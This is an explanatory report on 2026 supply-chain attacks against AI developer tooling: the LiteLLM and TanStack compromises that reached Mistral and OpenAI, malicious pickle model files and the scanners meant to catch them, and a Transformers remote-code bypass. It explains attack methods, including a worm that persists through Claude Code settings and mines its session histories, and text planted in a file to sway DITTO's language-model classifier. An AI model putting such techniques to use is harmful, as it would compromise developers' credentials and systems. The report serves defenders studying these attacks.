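The evidence that TeamPCP was responsible is fairly strong. The Trivy malware contained the group's name, which anyone could have put there, but Aqua also found technical similarities to the group's earlier tools, and TeamPCP publicly claimed the LiteLLM attack. The group usually plants malware in a tool that developers use, steals their credentials, and uses those to plant malware in the next tool, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*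 (Krebs, 2026). Datadog reports that in March the group moved this way from Trivy to npm packages, Aqua's internal repositories and the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. It reached Telnyx, a package for phone services, three days after LiteLLM, and TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in May.

Shai-Hulud, a 2025 worm, had worked in much the same way, and some reports attribute it to TeamPCP too. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that there are "absolutely no indications" of this and that the group copied the worm later.

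A Google researcher had joined the group's private chat and found a server full of stolen credentials, according to 24 Канал's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian report based on an Ars Technica story. Google then sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers so that they could cancel the keys, which may have prevented a good deal of harm.

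On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials.

### The second compromise, October 2026

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release pipeline after March, but on 21 October attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official Docker images also carried the malware, for slightly longer. The malware again ran whenever Python started, and also looked for the login files of coding tools such as Claude and Codex.

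Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They altered the pipeline and started a release with the first account, approved the release with the second, and deleted the records with the third. After March, PyPI had advised projects to use trusted publishing and to require a human review before each release. Neither measure helps much against someone who controls both the pipeline and the reviewer's account.

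LiteLLM believes the attackers found the engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of its internal gateway, which was open to the internet. The company had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, include a user's GitHub token in text that passed through the gateway. A gateway set to log that text would store the token.

The company first suspected that the attackers had entered the gateway through a recently patched vulnerability. GitGuardian's update of 3 November traces the incident to an administrative key exposed in a public repository. Someone had deleted the file containing the key, but nobody revoked the key, so it kept working for more than four months.

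## The TanStack compromise and the AI companies it reached, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attacker did this without stealing a password or a stored token. TanStack used trusted publishing, which doesn't need stored tokens, and the malicious packages carried valid proof that they came from TanStack's own pipeline. Within hours, a worm inside them had infected devices at two AI companies, Mistral and OpenAI.

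### Trusted publishing, attestations and SLSA levels

Under trusted publishing, a pipeline on GitHub identifies itself to the registry with an identity token it requests from GitHub. The token is a short-lived signed statement that names the project, the pipeline and the branch of the code. The registry compares these details with its own record and lets the pipeline publish if they match.

The pipeline can use the same identity to obtain a provenance attestation, a signed statement about where the package came from. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the identity token and issues a certificate, which the pipeline uses to sign the statement. npm has supported attestations since 2023, and the statement there records which GitHub pipeline built the package and from which commit (a saved state of the source code), according to getcommit.dev's *npm Trusted Publishing is a column now*.

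The value of that statement depends on how secure the build system is. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades this. Its *Build* track defines four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which helps to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to be hardened against tampering during the build.

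If an attacker replaces a finished package on its way to the registry, the Level 2 signature no longer matches, and anyone who checks it will notice. But if the attacker slips an altered file into the machine while it is building the package, a Level 2 service signs the result as usual.

### How the attacker published as TanStack

TanStack had an automated check that built each proposed change to measure its effect on the software's size. The check ran outsiders' code inside the project's environment, much the same mistake that had let attackers into Nx and PostHog in 2025. The check's author had tried to limit the risk by giving it read-only permissions, but that restriction didn't apply to the cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. The check shared this cache with the release pipeline.

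According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker proposed a change that looked like routine tidying on the morning of 11 May. An automated check built the change, and the attacker's code put altered files in the cache. At 11:31 UTC the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline, and the pipeline loaded the altered files. The malware took the pipeline's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The first batch appeared at 19:20. Six minutes later, a second run of the pipeline published another malicious version of each package.

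The malware had broken the project's tests, so both runs failed and the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step. npm accepted the packages anyway because the token was genuine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that the attacker had not changed the release pipeline's instructions. A maintainer who reread them would therefore have found nothing wrong.

None of the techniques was new. A security researcher had described the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker copied the token-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its author. TanStack believes the attack needed all three weaknesses (the unsafe check, the shared cache and the readable token), so fixing any one of them would have stopped it.

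TanStack had no alert of its own for unexpected releases. Automated scanning flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication, and an outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). But TanStack could not delete most of the versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. It had to mark them as deprecated and wait for npm to remove the files, which the postmortem says adds hours.

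One affected package, react-router, gets 12.7 million downloads a week by Snyk's count, or about 75,000 an hour. Most of those downloads may have been of older versions, and TanStack had not determined the number of malicious downloads when it published its postmortem. The broken tests probably kept that number down. TanStack admits that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

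### Mini Shai-Hulud

The malware belonged to a campaign that its makers called Mini Shai-Hulud, after the 2025 worm. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* dates the campaign to 29 April and reports an earlier attack on npm packages related to the software company SAP. TeamPCP, the group that claimed the LiteLLM attack, also claimed the TanStack attack.

The malware stole credentials and spread through its victims' other packages, as the 2025 worm had. But it sent the stolen data through an encrypted messaging network, so defenders could not simply block one of the attacker's servers. By Snyk's count, the May wave produced 373 malicious versions of 169 packages, including more than 40 from the automation company UiPath.

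Uninstalling an infected package didn't remove the worm. It copied itself into the project settings of VS Code, a popular code editor, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran again whenever the developer used either one in that project. It also searched the saved histories of Claude Code sessions, which can contain passwords and keys that came up during the work. (The attacker had labelled the original malicious commit as the work of "claude", but TanStack says this identity was fake.)

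Another part of the malware checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home directory if it did not. Victims therefore had to disable this part before cancelling the token, despite the usual advice to cancel stolen tokens immediately.

### Mistral's packages

Mistral, a French AI company, publishes packages that developers use to call its models from their own programs. Mistral (2026) traces the infection of those packages to a developer's device and reports no impact on its wider infrastructure.

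Late on 11 May the worm published nine malicious versions of three Mistral packages on npm. They were harmless because the script meant to start the malware pointed to a file that did not exist. A working malicious version of the Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI shortly after midnight UTC. When imported on a Linux machine, it downloaded a second program that searched for credentials in the background. The npm and PyPI releases were each available for roughly three hours.

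Mistral normally released this package through trusted publishing, but version 2.4.6 was uploaded another way. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's public code repository contains no commit, version label or pipeline run for that version. Setting up trusted publishing does not by itself disable older, less secure ways of uploading. The attacker most likely found an ordinary publishing token on the developer's device, though Mistral's advisory does not confirm this.

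### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a particular pipeline produced a file from a particular commit and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the code is safe, that the maintainers wanted to release it, or that no other code interfered with the build. TanStack's attestations were accurate because the packages came from its release pipeline, but the attacker's code was running in that pipeline at the time.

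An installer could apply several rules to a new release, and they give different results for the two attacks:

| Installer's rule | TanStack's malicious versions | mistralai 2.4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any release | Installs | Installs |
| Require a valid attestation | Installs | Refuses |
| Require an attestation from the expected pipeline and branch | Installs | Refuses |
| Require a SLSA Level 3 build | Refuses | Refuses |
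| Wait three days after publication | Refuses | Refuses |

Snyk advises maintainers to register an exact pipeline and branch for trusted publishing, rather than a whole repository. This advice is sensible, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the stolen token came from the right pipeline on the right branch.

Even the simplest provenance check would have caught mistralai 2.4.6, but installers don't normally make one. The registry shows provenance on a package's web page, but as getcommit.dev points out, developers install packages from the command line, where they never see it. The malicious Nx releases in 2025 lacked an attestation, and developers missed that warning for the same reason.

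Most uploads to PyPI still didn't use trusted publishing in 2025, so an installer that refused every release without an attestation would block most new ones. A more practical rule, which pnpm offers as an option, is to refuse a release only if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a similar option for Python, a new lockfile format that can record a package's attestations so that a reviewer can see if they disappear in an update. This works only if the package had attestations to begin with and a person or program checks the lockfile.

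### The reply from provenance's defenders

Snyk called the attack the first npm worm with valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. In *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), SLSA's maintainers agree that the attestations were valid but point out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 build service must prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and must keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it builds. The attack on TanStack depended on a shared cache and an exposed identity token, so a service that met Level 3 would have blocked it.

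SLSA is right about this, so the attack is weak evidence against provenance in general and stronger evidence against treating any valid signature as a sign of safety. Level 2 still helps against fake packages uploaded under similar names, because the uploader cannot produce an attestation from the real project.

To reach Level 3 on GitHub, though, developers have to use a shared build pipeline instead of writing their own, and then they all depend on whoever controls it. Level 3 also covers only the build, so users can't tell from it whether the source code was malicious or whether an unsafe check gave an outsider access to the project.

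A second attack, on 1 June 2026, showed why that matters. An attacker took over a GitHub account and added commits outside the normal branches of a Red Hat project. They then started the project's existing pipeline, which published 32 malicious packages with valid attestations, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*. Better isolation between builds would probably not have helped, because the pipeline built malicious code that the attacker had supplied as source. SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which record whether somebody reviewed a change and whether branch protections were on. An installer or registry would still have to enforce those levels.

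SLSA also suggests watching for releases that come from failed pipeline runs, which would have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only catches attacks that make the run fail. A stronger check is for an independent group to rebuild the package from its source on separate machines and compare the results. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected the second build, so the two packages would have differed. The comparison is harder for the many packages whose files differ from one build to the next even without tampering.

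The most direct fix is probably to have a person approve each release. TanStack's postmortem criticizes trusted publishing for lacking this step, and getcommit.dev recommends npm's staged publishing, which adds it. The TanStack attacker had a pipeline's identity but not a maintainer's second factor, which approval requires, so the packages would have stayed unpublished. However, releases would no longer be fully automatic, and a maintainer who approves dozens a week may stop looking closely.

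### OpenAI and the Axios compromise

OpenAI had already dealt with one compromised npm package, axios, that spring. On 31 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios with an extra dependency that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026), Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. The attackers had approached many well-known JavaScript maintainers. One of them, who writes Adventures in Nodeland, describes a polite, urgent contact who kept pressing the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link.

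The malicious versions were available for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. In that time, OpenAI's pipeline for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them. The pipeline had access to a code-signing certificate, which Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could make malware look like ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order of the pipeline's steps. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It blamed two settings in the pipeline. One component was identified by a movable version label instead of a commit hash, the same weakness that exposed Trivy's users, and the pipeline had no minimum age for new packages.

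Three days after that deadline, the TanStack malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. It used their access to reach some of the company's internal code repositories and stole what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material". The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and the company says its Android signing keys were also affected. OpenAI replaced all of them, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June.

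OpenAI delayed cancelling the old Mac certificate because doing so immediately could have stopped legitimate apps from opening. In the meantime, it arranged to block new notarizations under that certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on an app, and Macs by default refuse to open downloaded apps that lack it. A thief could still have signed a fake app, but most users' Macs would have rejected it.

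OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, reached customer data or misused the stolen credentials. This is the company's own account, although it hired an outside forensics firm. It based at least the finding about its software on specific checks, reviewing every notarization made with the old certificates and examining its published apps for unauthorised changes. OpenAI confirmed that credentials were stolen from its code repositories, so this breach was more serious than the one in March.

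Other victims faced extortion, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intruders got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### Waiting before installing

After the axios incident, OpenAI began setting a minimum release age for packages on its machines, but the two infected devices had not yet received the setting. OpenAI says the updated configuration would have prevented the download. That is very likely true, because scanners and researchers identified the malicious TanStack packages within half an hour.

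The setting, called minimumReleaseAge in pnpm, is the number of minutes that must pass after a version is published before the installer will accept it (Rush Stack, *PnpmOptionsConfiguration.minimumReleaseAge property*). Developers also call this a cooldown. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, credits the name to William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025. A seven-day wait would have blocked eight of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined, because in those eight the malicious version was available for less than a week, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*.

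Support for the setting has spread quickly. pnpm and Yarn both added it in September 2025, according to Willison's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026). But each tool implements it differently, which can cause mistakes. npm measures the waiting period in days and pnpm in minutes, according to Cloudsmith's *How to configure time for cooldown policies*, so a developer who copies npm's value of 2 into pnpm gets a wait of two minutes instead of two days.

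A cooldown also protects only the machines and projects where someone has configured it, as OpenAI discovered. A developer can bypass a project's setting by installing a package outside the project. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* adds that AI coding agents now choose many of the packages developers install, and may suggest an install command the setting doesn't cover. ActiveState sells an alternative to cooldowns, but the problem it describes is real.

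The main objection to dependency cooldowns is that somebody has to install first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, staying safe because those who install immediately get hacked and raise the alarm. On this view, if everyone waited the same seven days, nobody would discover the malware until day seven.

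Woodruff replied in a forum thread that carlana opened about Paterson's essay. He grants that waiting is a form of free-riding, but says that people who wait are free-riding on security companies, which are paid to find malware first and can do so by scanning new releases, without anyone being hacked. He cites Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanners found. LiteLLM is a poor example, since engineers discovered that malware after it crashed their machines. The TanStack attack supports him well, because automated scanners flagged every malicious version within six minutes.

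This answers the claim that cooldowns would fail if everybody used them, but not Paterson's complaint about fairness. If scanners can find the malware without victims, there is little reason to let anyone install it before the scanners finish. Paterson would have the registry hold every new release for a few days, during which scanners could examine it and maintainers would get a notice that it was coming. The delay would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing release.

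Woodruff agrees that a queue would be more correct, but thinks it would be much harder to introduce. Urgent security fixes would need exceptions, and PyPI or npm would have to decide which releases deserved one. Debian has a limited set of trusted packagers, whereas almost anyone can publish on PyPI. Individual cooldowns are less fair, but a company can turn them on without waiting for a registry to act.

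Attackers can adapt to either kind of delay by making their malware lie dormant until the delay is over. This would defeat scanners that only run a package and watch what it does, though a scanner that reads the code might still find it.

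## Model files that run code when opened

Opening a downloaded model in Python's pickle format can run commands that the uploader chose, even though the user expects only to load numbers. Those commands have the same access to tokens and cloud keys that a malicious package would have. Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), but people still share a great many models as pickle files.

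### How pickle works

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out in order. Python keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where instructions add items to the top or take them off. Most instructions are harmless, such as "put this number on the stack". But some fetch a function by name, and others call a function that is on the stack.

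Here is a complete pickle file, with its instructions put into words:

1. Fetch Python's `print` function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text up as the input for a function.
4. Take the function and its input off the stack, call the function, and put the result back.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Anyone who opens this file sees "hello" on the screen. If someone replaces `print` with Python's function for running operating-system commands, and "hello" with `date`, opening the file runs the command `date` and shows today's date. An attacker would choose a command that downloads malware or sends out the user's tokens. The victim doesn't have to use the model, because step 4 happens while the file is loading.

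Pickle allows function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt from plain data alone. A model may contain a custom layer that only its own library can construct, so a pickle file can specify the function that restores each object. Python doesn't check whether that function has anything to do with models. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trace pickle's dominance to PyTorch, the main framework for building models, which made pickle the standard way to save them in 2018.

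### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues surveyed the repositories on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model, and more than a fifth offered no other format. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also held a copy in safetensors, a format that stores only weights, and many users probably loaded that copy instead of the pickle file.

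A later survey, *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026), found pickle models in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier survey, which found 45%, also covered older repositories and identified pickle files by their extensions alone, which overcounts somewhat, so the difference doesn't show that pickle use fell that far in a year. Together, the surveys suggest that most new models avoid pickle but many people still use older models that use it.

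The exceptions include well-known publishers. The most popular pickle model in the second survey came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. Modifying a model can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors.

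### The nullifAI models

In January 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The company published the case in February under the name nullifAI. Both models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. The pickle data began with the malicious instructions and broke off in an error shortly after them.

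Hugging Face was using Picklescan, a program that searches pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. PyTorch normally compresses its files in ZIP format, but the attacker had compressed these models in 7z format. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. Even in a ZIP file, the damaged data would have prevented detection, because Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious command runs before Python reaches the damage.

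ReversingLabs confirmed the second problem with two harmless files. The first was a valid pickle file that created a small text file when opened, and Picklescan correctly warned about it. The second differed by one byte near the end, which made it invalid. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also reported an error when it opened the file, but it had already created the text file.

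ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to detect dangerous functions in broken files. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in Picklescan's failures, but its test is easy to repeat and Hugging Face's fix supports its finding.

The two models probably did little harm. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open 7z files, so a victim would first have had to unpack the model some other way. The uploader hadn't imitated a popular model either, and ReversingLabs thinks the pair was probably a trial of the technique rather than a serious attempt to infect people.

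### Lists of forbidden functions

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but chose to make it as safe as possible. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners that now check Hugging Face's models: Picklescan, two commercial model scanners and two general malware checkers.

Scanners that look for forbidden functions need a complete list of them, which is hard to maintain because Python's libraries contain a huge number of functions and some run commands indirectly. Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use. Nearly all of them got past the four scanners tested, and the best scanner missed 89%. The researchers also found 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks open pickle data, and the scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

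Scanner developers have since addressed some of these attacks. In tests that Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026, six of eight scanners detected an example of the earlier attacks. But the researchers also introduced new attacks, the strongest of which had a 63% success rate across ten scanners. An updated list helps much less against new attacks than against those already reported.

The other problem is that harmless models use some of the same functions as attackers. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO image-recognition models also use it when they load. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

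Another 2,998 of the 8,859 files with scan results carried the label "caution", which leaves the decision to the user. That decision can take more work than most users would do for every download. To establish that one such model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to go through its loading instructions and then read the source code of flair, the text-processing library that created it.

### Allowing only what a model needs

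The opposite approach is to list the functions a file may use and refuse everything else. PyTorch introduced a loader that does this in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. It allows only a small set of functions, mostly for rebuilding weights.

Kellas and colleagues tested the loader on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. It blocked all the malicious models but also refused 95 of the harmless ones. All 95 came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two generations of YOLO. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models a test includes. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would refuse.

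Users can add functions to PyTorch's list, but they have to decide which ones are safe. Flair's developers instead turned the restriction off inside their library so that its models would load. This is arguably worse than having the models fail to load, because flair's users may believe that PyTorch's protection is still on.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find what its models contain and which functions Python needs to restore them. The analysis takes about 14 seconds and needs repeating only when the library changes. PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the list. If loading a file requires a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an empty placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This allows many models to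 load even though they contain details of their training that are no longer needed.

PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models, and it loaded 201 of the harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 it refused, 44 were YOLO models, mainly because these files refer to the same library's functions by inconsistent names. It also failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted. The median slowdown is only 1.75%, but the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked, so most developers could not yet simply switch PickleBall on.

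Its lists are also longer than they need to be. The harmless models called between 2 and 11 different functions, while each list allowed at least 61. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack.

### Judging a function by how the file uses it

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, is designed to distinguish harmless uses of `getattr` from malicious ones. It starts loading the model with the framework's own loader, so it can handle packaging that some scanners don't recognise. When the loader reaches the pickle data, DITTO takes over and simulates the instructions. It records which functions the file would fetch and call, and with what input, but doesn't run the dangerous ones.

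DITTO then removes the routine steps from this record and gives the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. In one malicious file, removing the routine steps left only two of the 258 recorded. One fetched `eval`, a function that runs any Python code given to it as text, and the other called it on the attacker's code.

The test set had 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. DITTO detected all the malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run. The table compares these results with those of the other tools.

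| Defence | Tested by | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (list of forbidden functions) | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% | False warnings to check |
| ModelScan, second test | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% | Also failed to scan a fifth of the files |
| ModelTracer (opens the model and watches for forbidden actions) | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% | Has to open a suspect file to test it |
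| Picklescan (forbidden and permitted functions) | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% | Many false warnings to check |
| Fickling (short list of permitted functions) | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% | Almost every model triggers a warning |
| DITTO (examines how functions are used) | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | About four seconds per file |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% | No flair, PyAnnote or YOLO models by default |
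| PickleBall (a list for each library) | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% | Most YOLO models don't load |

Qin and colleagues' rates leave out any file that a scanner failed to process, and Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed on seven of the malicious files. Picklescan's 0% in the third column therefore means it missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan. The two tests also overlap, since 83 of the 92 malicious models in the second come from the first. Earlier scanners had found nearly all of those 83, so neither test provides much evidence about attacks nobody has noticed yet.

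DITTO's result also depends on which language model makes the final decision. The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to make the language model classify it as normal. This failed in the one example the researchers describe, but that is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand an attacker who can keep trying different wordings.

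Even DITTO's false-alarm rate would create a lot of work on a large model hub, because malicious models are so rare. In 2024 a scanner called MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. (It could only count what it detected, so the true number may be higher.) At that rate, a million models would include

1,000,000 × 91 / 705,000 ≈ 129 malicious ones.

DITTO would flag these and about 7,000 harmless models, so roughly one warning in 55 would be real. Picklescan's false-positive rate of 28.7% would produce 287,000 false warnings, and only about one warning in 2,200 would be real. A hub could plausibly have people check DITTO's warnings, but not Picklescan's.

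Researchers also disagree about whether PyTorch's restricted loader is as secure as these tests suggest. Pradhan and colleagues say that one of their attacks is the first to get past it. Qin and colleagues, who published three months later, say that nobody has found a way to attack the loader by combining the functions on its list. They may both be right, because the new attack works differently. But Qin and colleagues didn't include it in their test, and until someone does, the loader's perfect score applies only to older attacks. The answer also affects the other two tools, because PickleBall borrows PyTorch's list for some components and DITTO uses it to decide which functions need no further examination.

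### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command that would run when the file is loaded. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure based on independent audits. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, also has no known dangerous instructions.

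Safetensors is less flexible because it can't store custom Python objects, so the library has to rebuild the model's structure from its own code and then fill in the weights. This works well for most language models, and their developers have largely switched. Switching is harder for libraries such as YOLO and flair, which save the whole model as one object, and converting between formats can introduce errors.

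Publishers who convert a model to safetensors tend to leave the old pickle file in the repository so that older programs still work. The conversion protects only people who load the safetensors copy. If two models are otherwise similar, the one available in safetensors is clearly the better option. When only pickle is available, PyTorch's restricted loader is a reasonable fallback.

### How far flagged models spread

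Developers use models despite warnings on Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for problems with loading, and searched for their names in public code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 1,239 web applications also referred to at least one flagged model.

Again, a flag doesn't prove an attack. The flagged model referenced most often in code is a test model from Hugging Face itself, and developers mainly use it for automated checks. YOLO11, the flagged model that people fine-tune most often, has 100 direct descendants, and DITTO judged it harmless.

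People who fine-tune a pickle model usually save the result in that format too, so the unsafe format can persist long after the original publisher has stopped using it. The same study traced 24 models descended from the popular sentiment classifier and found that only four had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked how developers' code loads the flagged models, and found 533 places where it opened pickle files without adequate protection. In 272 of these, the code used a loading function that has no safety setting. In the other 261, the developer had left the setting out or turned it off. The second figure probably overstates the current danger, because recent versions of PyTorch turn this setting on by default. In 48 places, the code explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code.

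### The Transformers flaw of June 2026

That permission is a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Some models need custom Python code, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run code from a model's repository if the setting is "true". Cautious users leave it at "false" and choose models in the safetensors format. Until 2026, doing both seemed to rule out malicious code in a downloaded model.

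On 4 June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a way around it, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports. An attacker could name a second repository in one field of the model's configuration file, a short text file that describes the model's structure, according to OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE 2026 4372*. When someone loaded the model with the standard command, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's full privileges, even when `trust_remote_code` was set to "false". The user saw nothing unusual.

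The attack works even if the weights are in valid safetensors files. DITTO and PickleBall would not have stopped it, because they examine pickle data and this attack needs none. Safetensors worked as designed, but people often wrongly assume that a model is safe because its weights are. The library that loads a model also reads the configuration and other files in its repository, any of which can trigger a bug in the library's own code.

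Sources disagree about which users were at risk. OSV lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0, which fixed the flaw. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* lists only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional "kernels" package. The narrower range fits the mechanism better, since the malicious code arrived as a downloaded kernel, a small program that speeds up part of a model's calculations. SC Media also estimates 232 million downloads. As with LiteLLM, the number of machines must be far smaller, and not all of them would have had the optional package.

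Researchers soon found similar mistakes in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws that each let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, again despite the setting that should have prevented this.

Transformers had another problem with the order of its steps. In a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, Kemerer (2026) describes a function that saves a repository's code to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusts the repository. Even if the user says no, the code stays on the disk, and Transformers may run it later when the user loads a model they do trust. Hugging Face had not released a fix when the note appeared on 1 September. Kemerer advises users not to call the function on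 untrusted repositories, and to check or clear the folder where Transformers keeps downloaded code.

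## Fake and booby-trapped models on Hugging Face, 2026

Attackers on Hugging Face don't need a flaw like the one in Transformers if they can get the user to help. In three cases from 2026, the user had to run a script, let a model run its own code, or paste a command the model printed. Some models in the third case also worked against users who had given an AI agent permission to run commands.

### The fake Privacy Filter, May 2026

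In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News. It is listed on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter, the account name followed by the model name. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They added an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

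The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows, and on other systems the script failed without an error message.

A pickle scanner could not have caught this attack, because the harmful code was in an ordinary Python script. The password-stealing program wasn't in the repository, and the attackers could replace it without changing anything on Hugging Face. But anyone who read the script would have found a suspicious function that supposedly verified a file's integrity but instead turned off a security check on web connections and passed downloaded text to the command line. An even simpler check was to compare the account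 name with OpenAI's.

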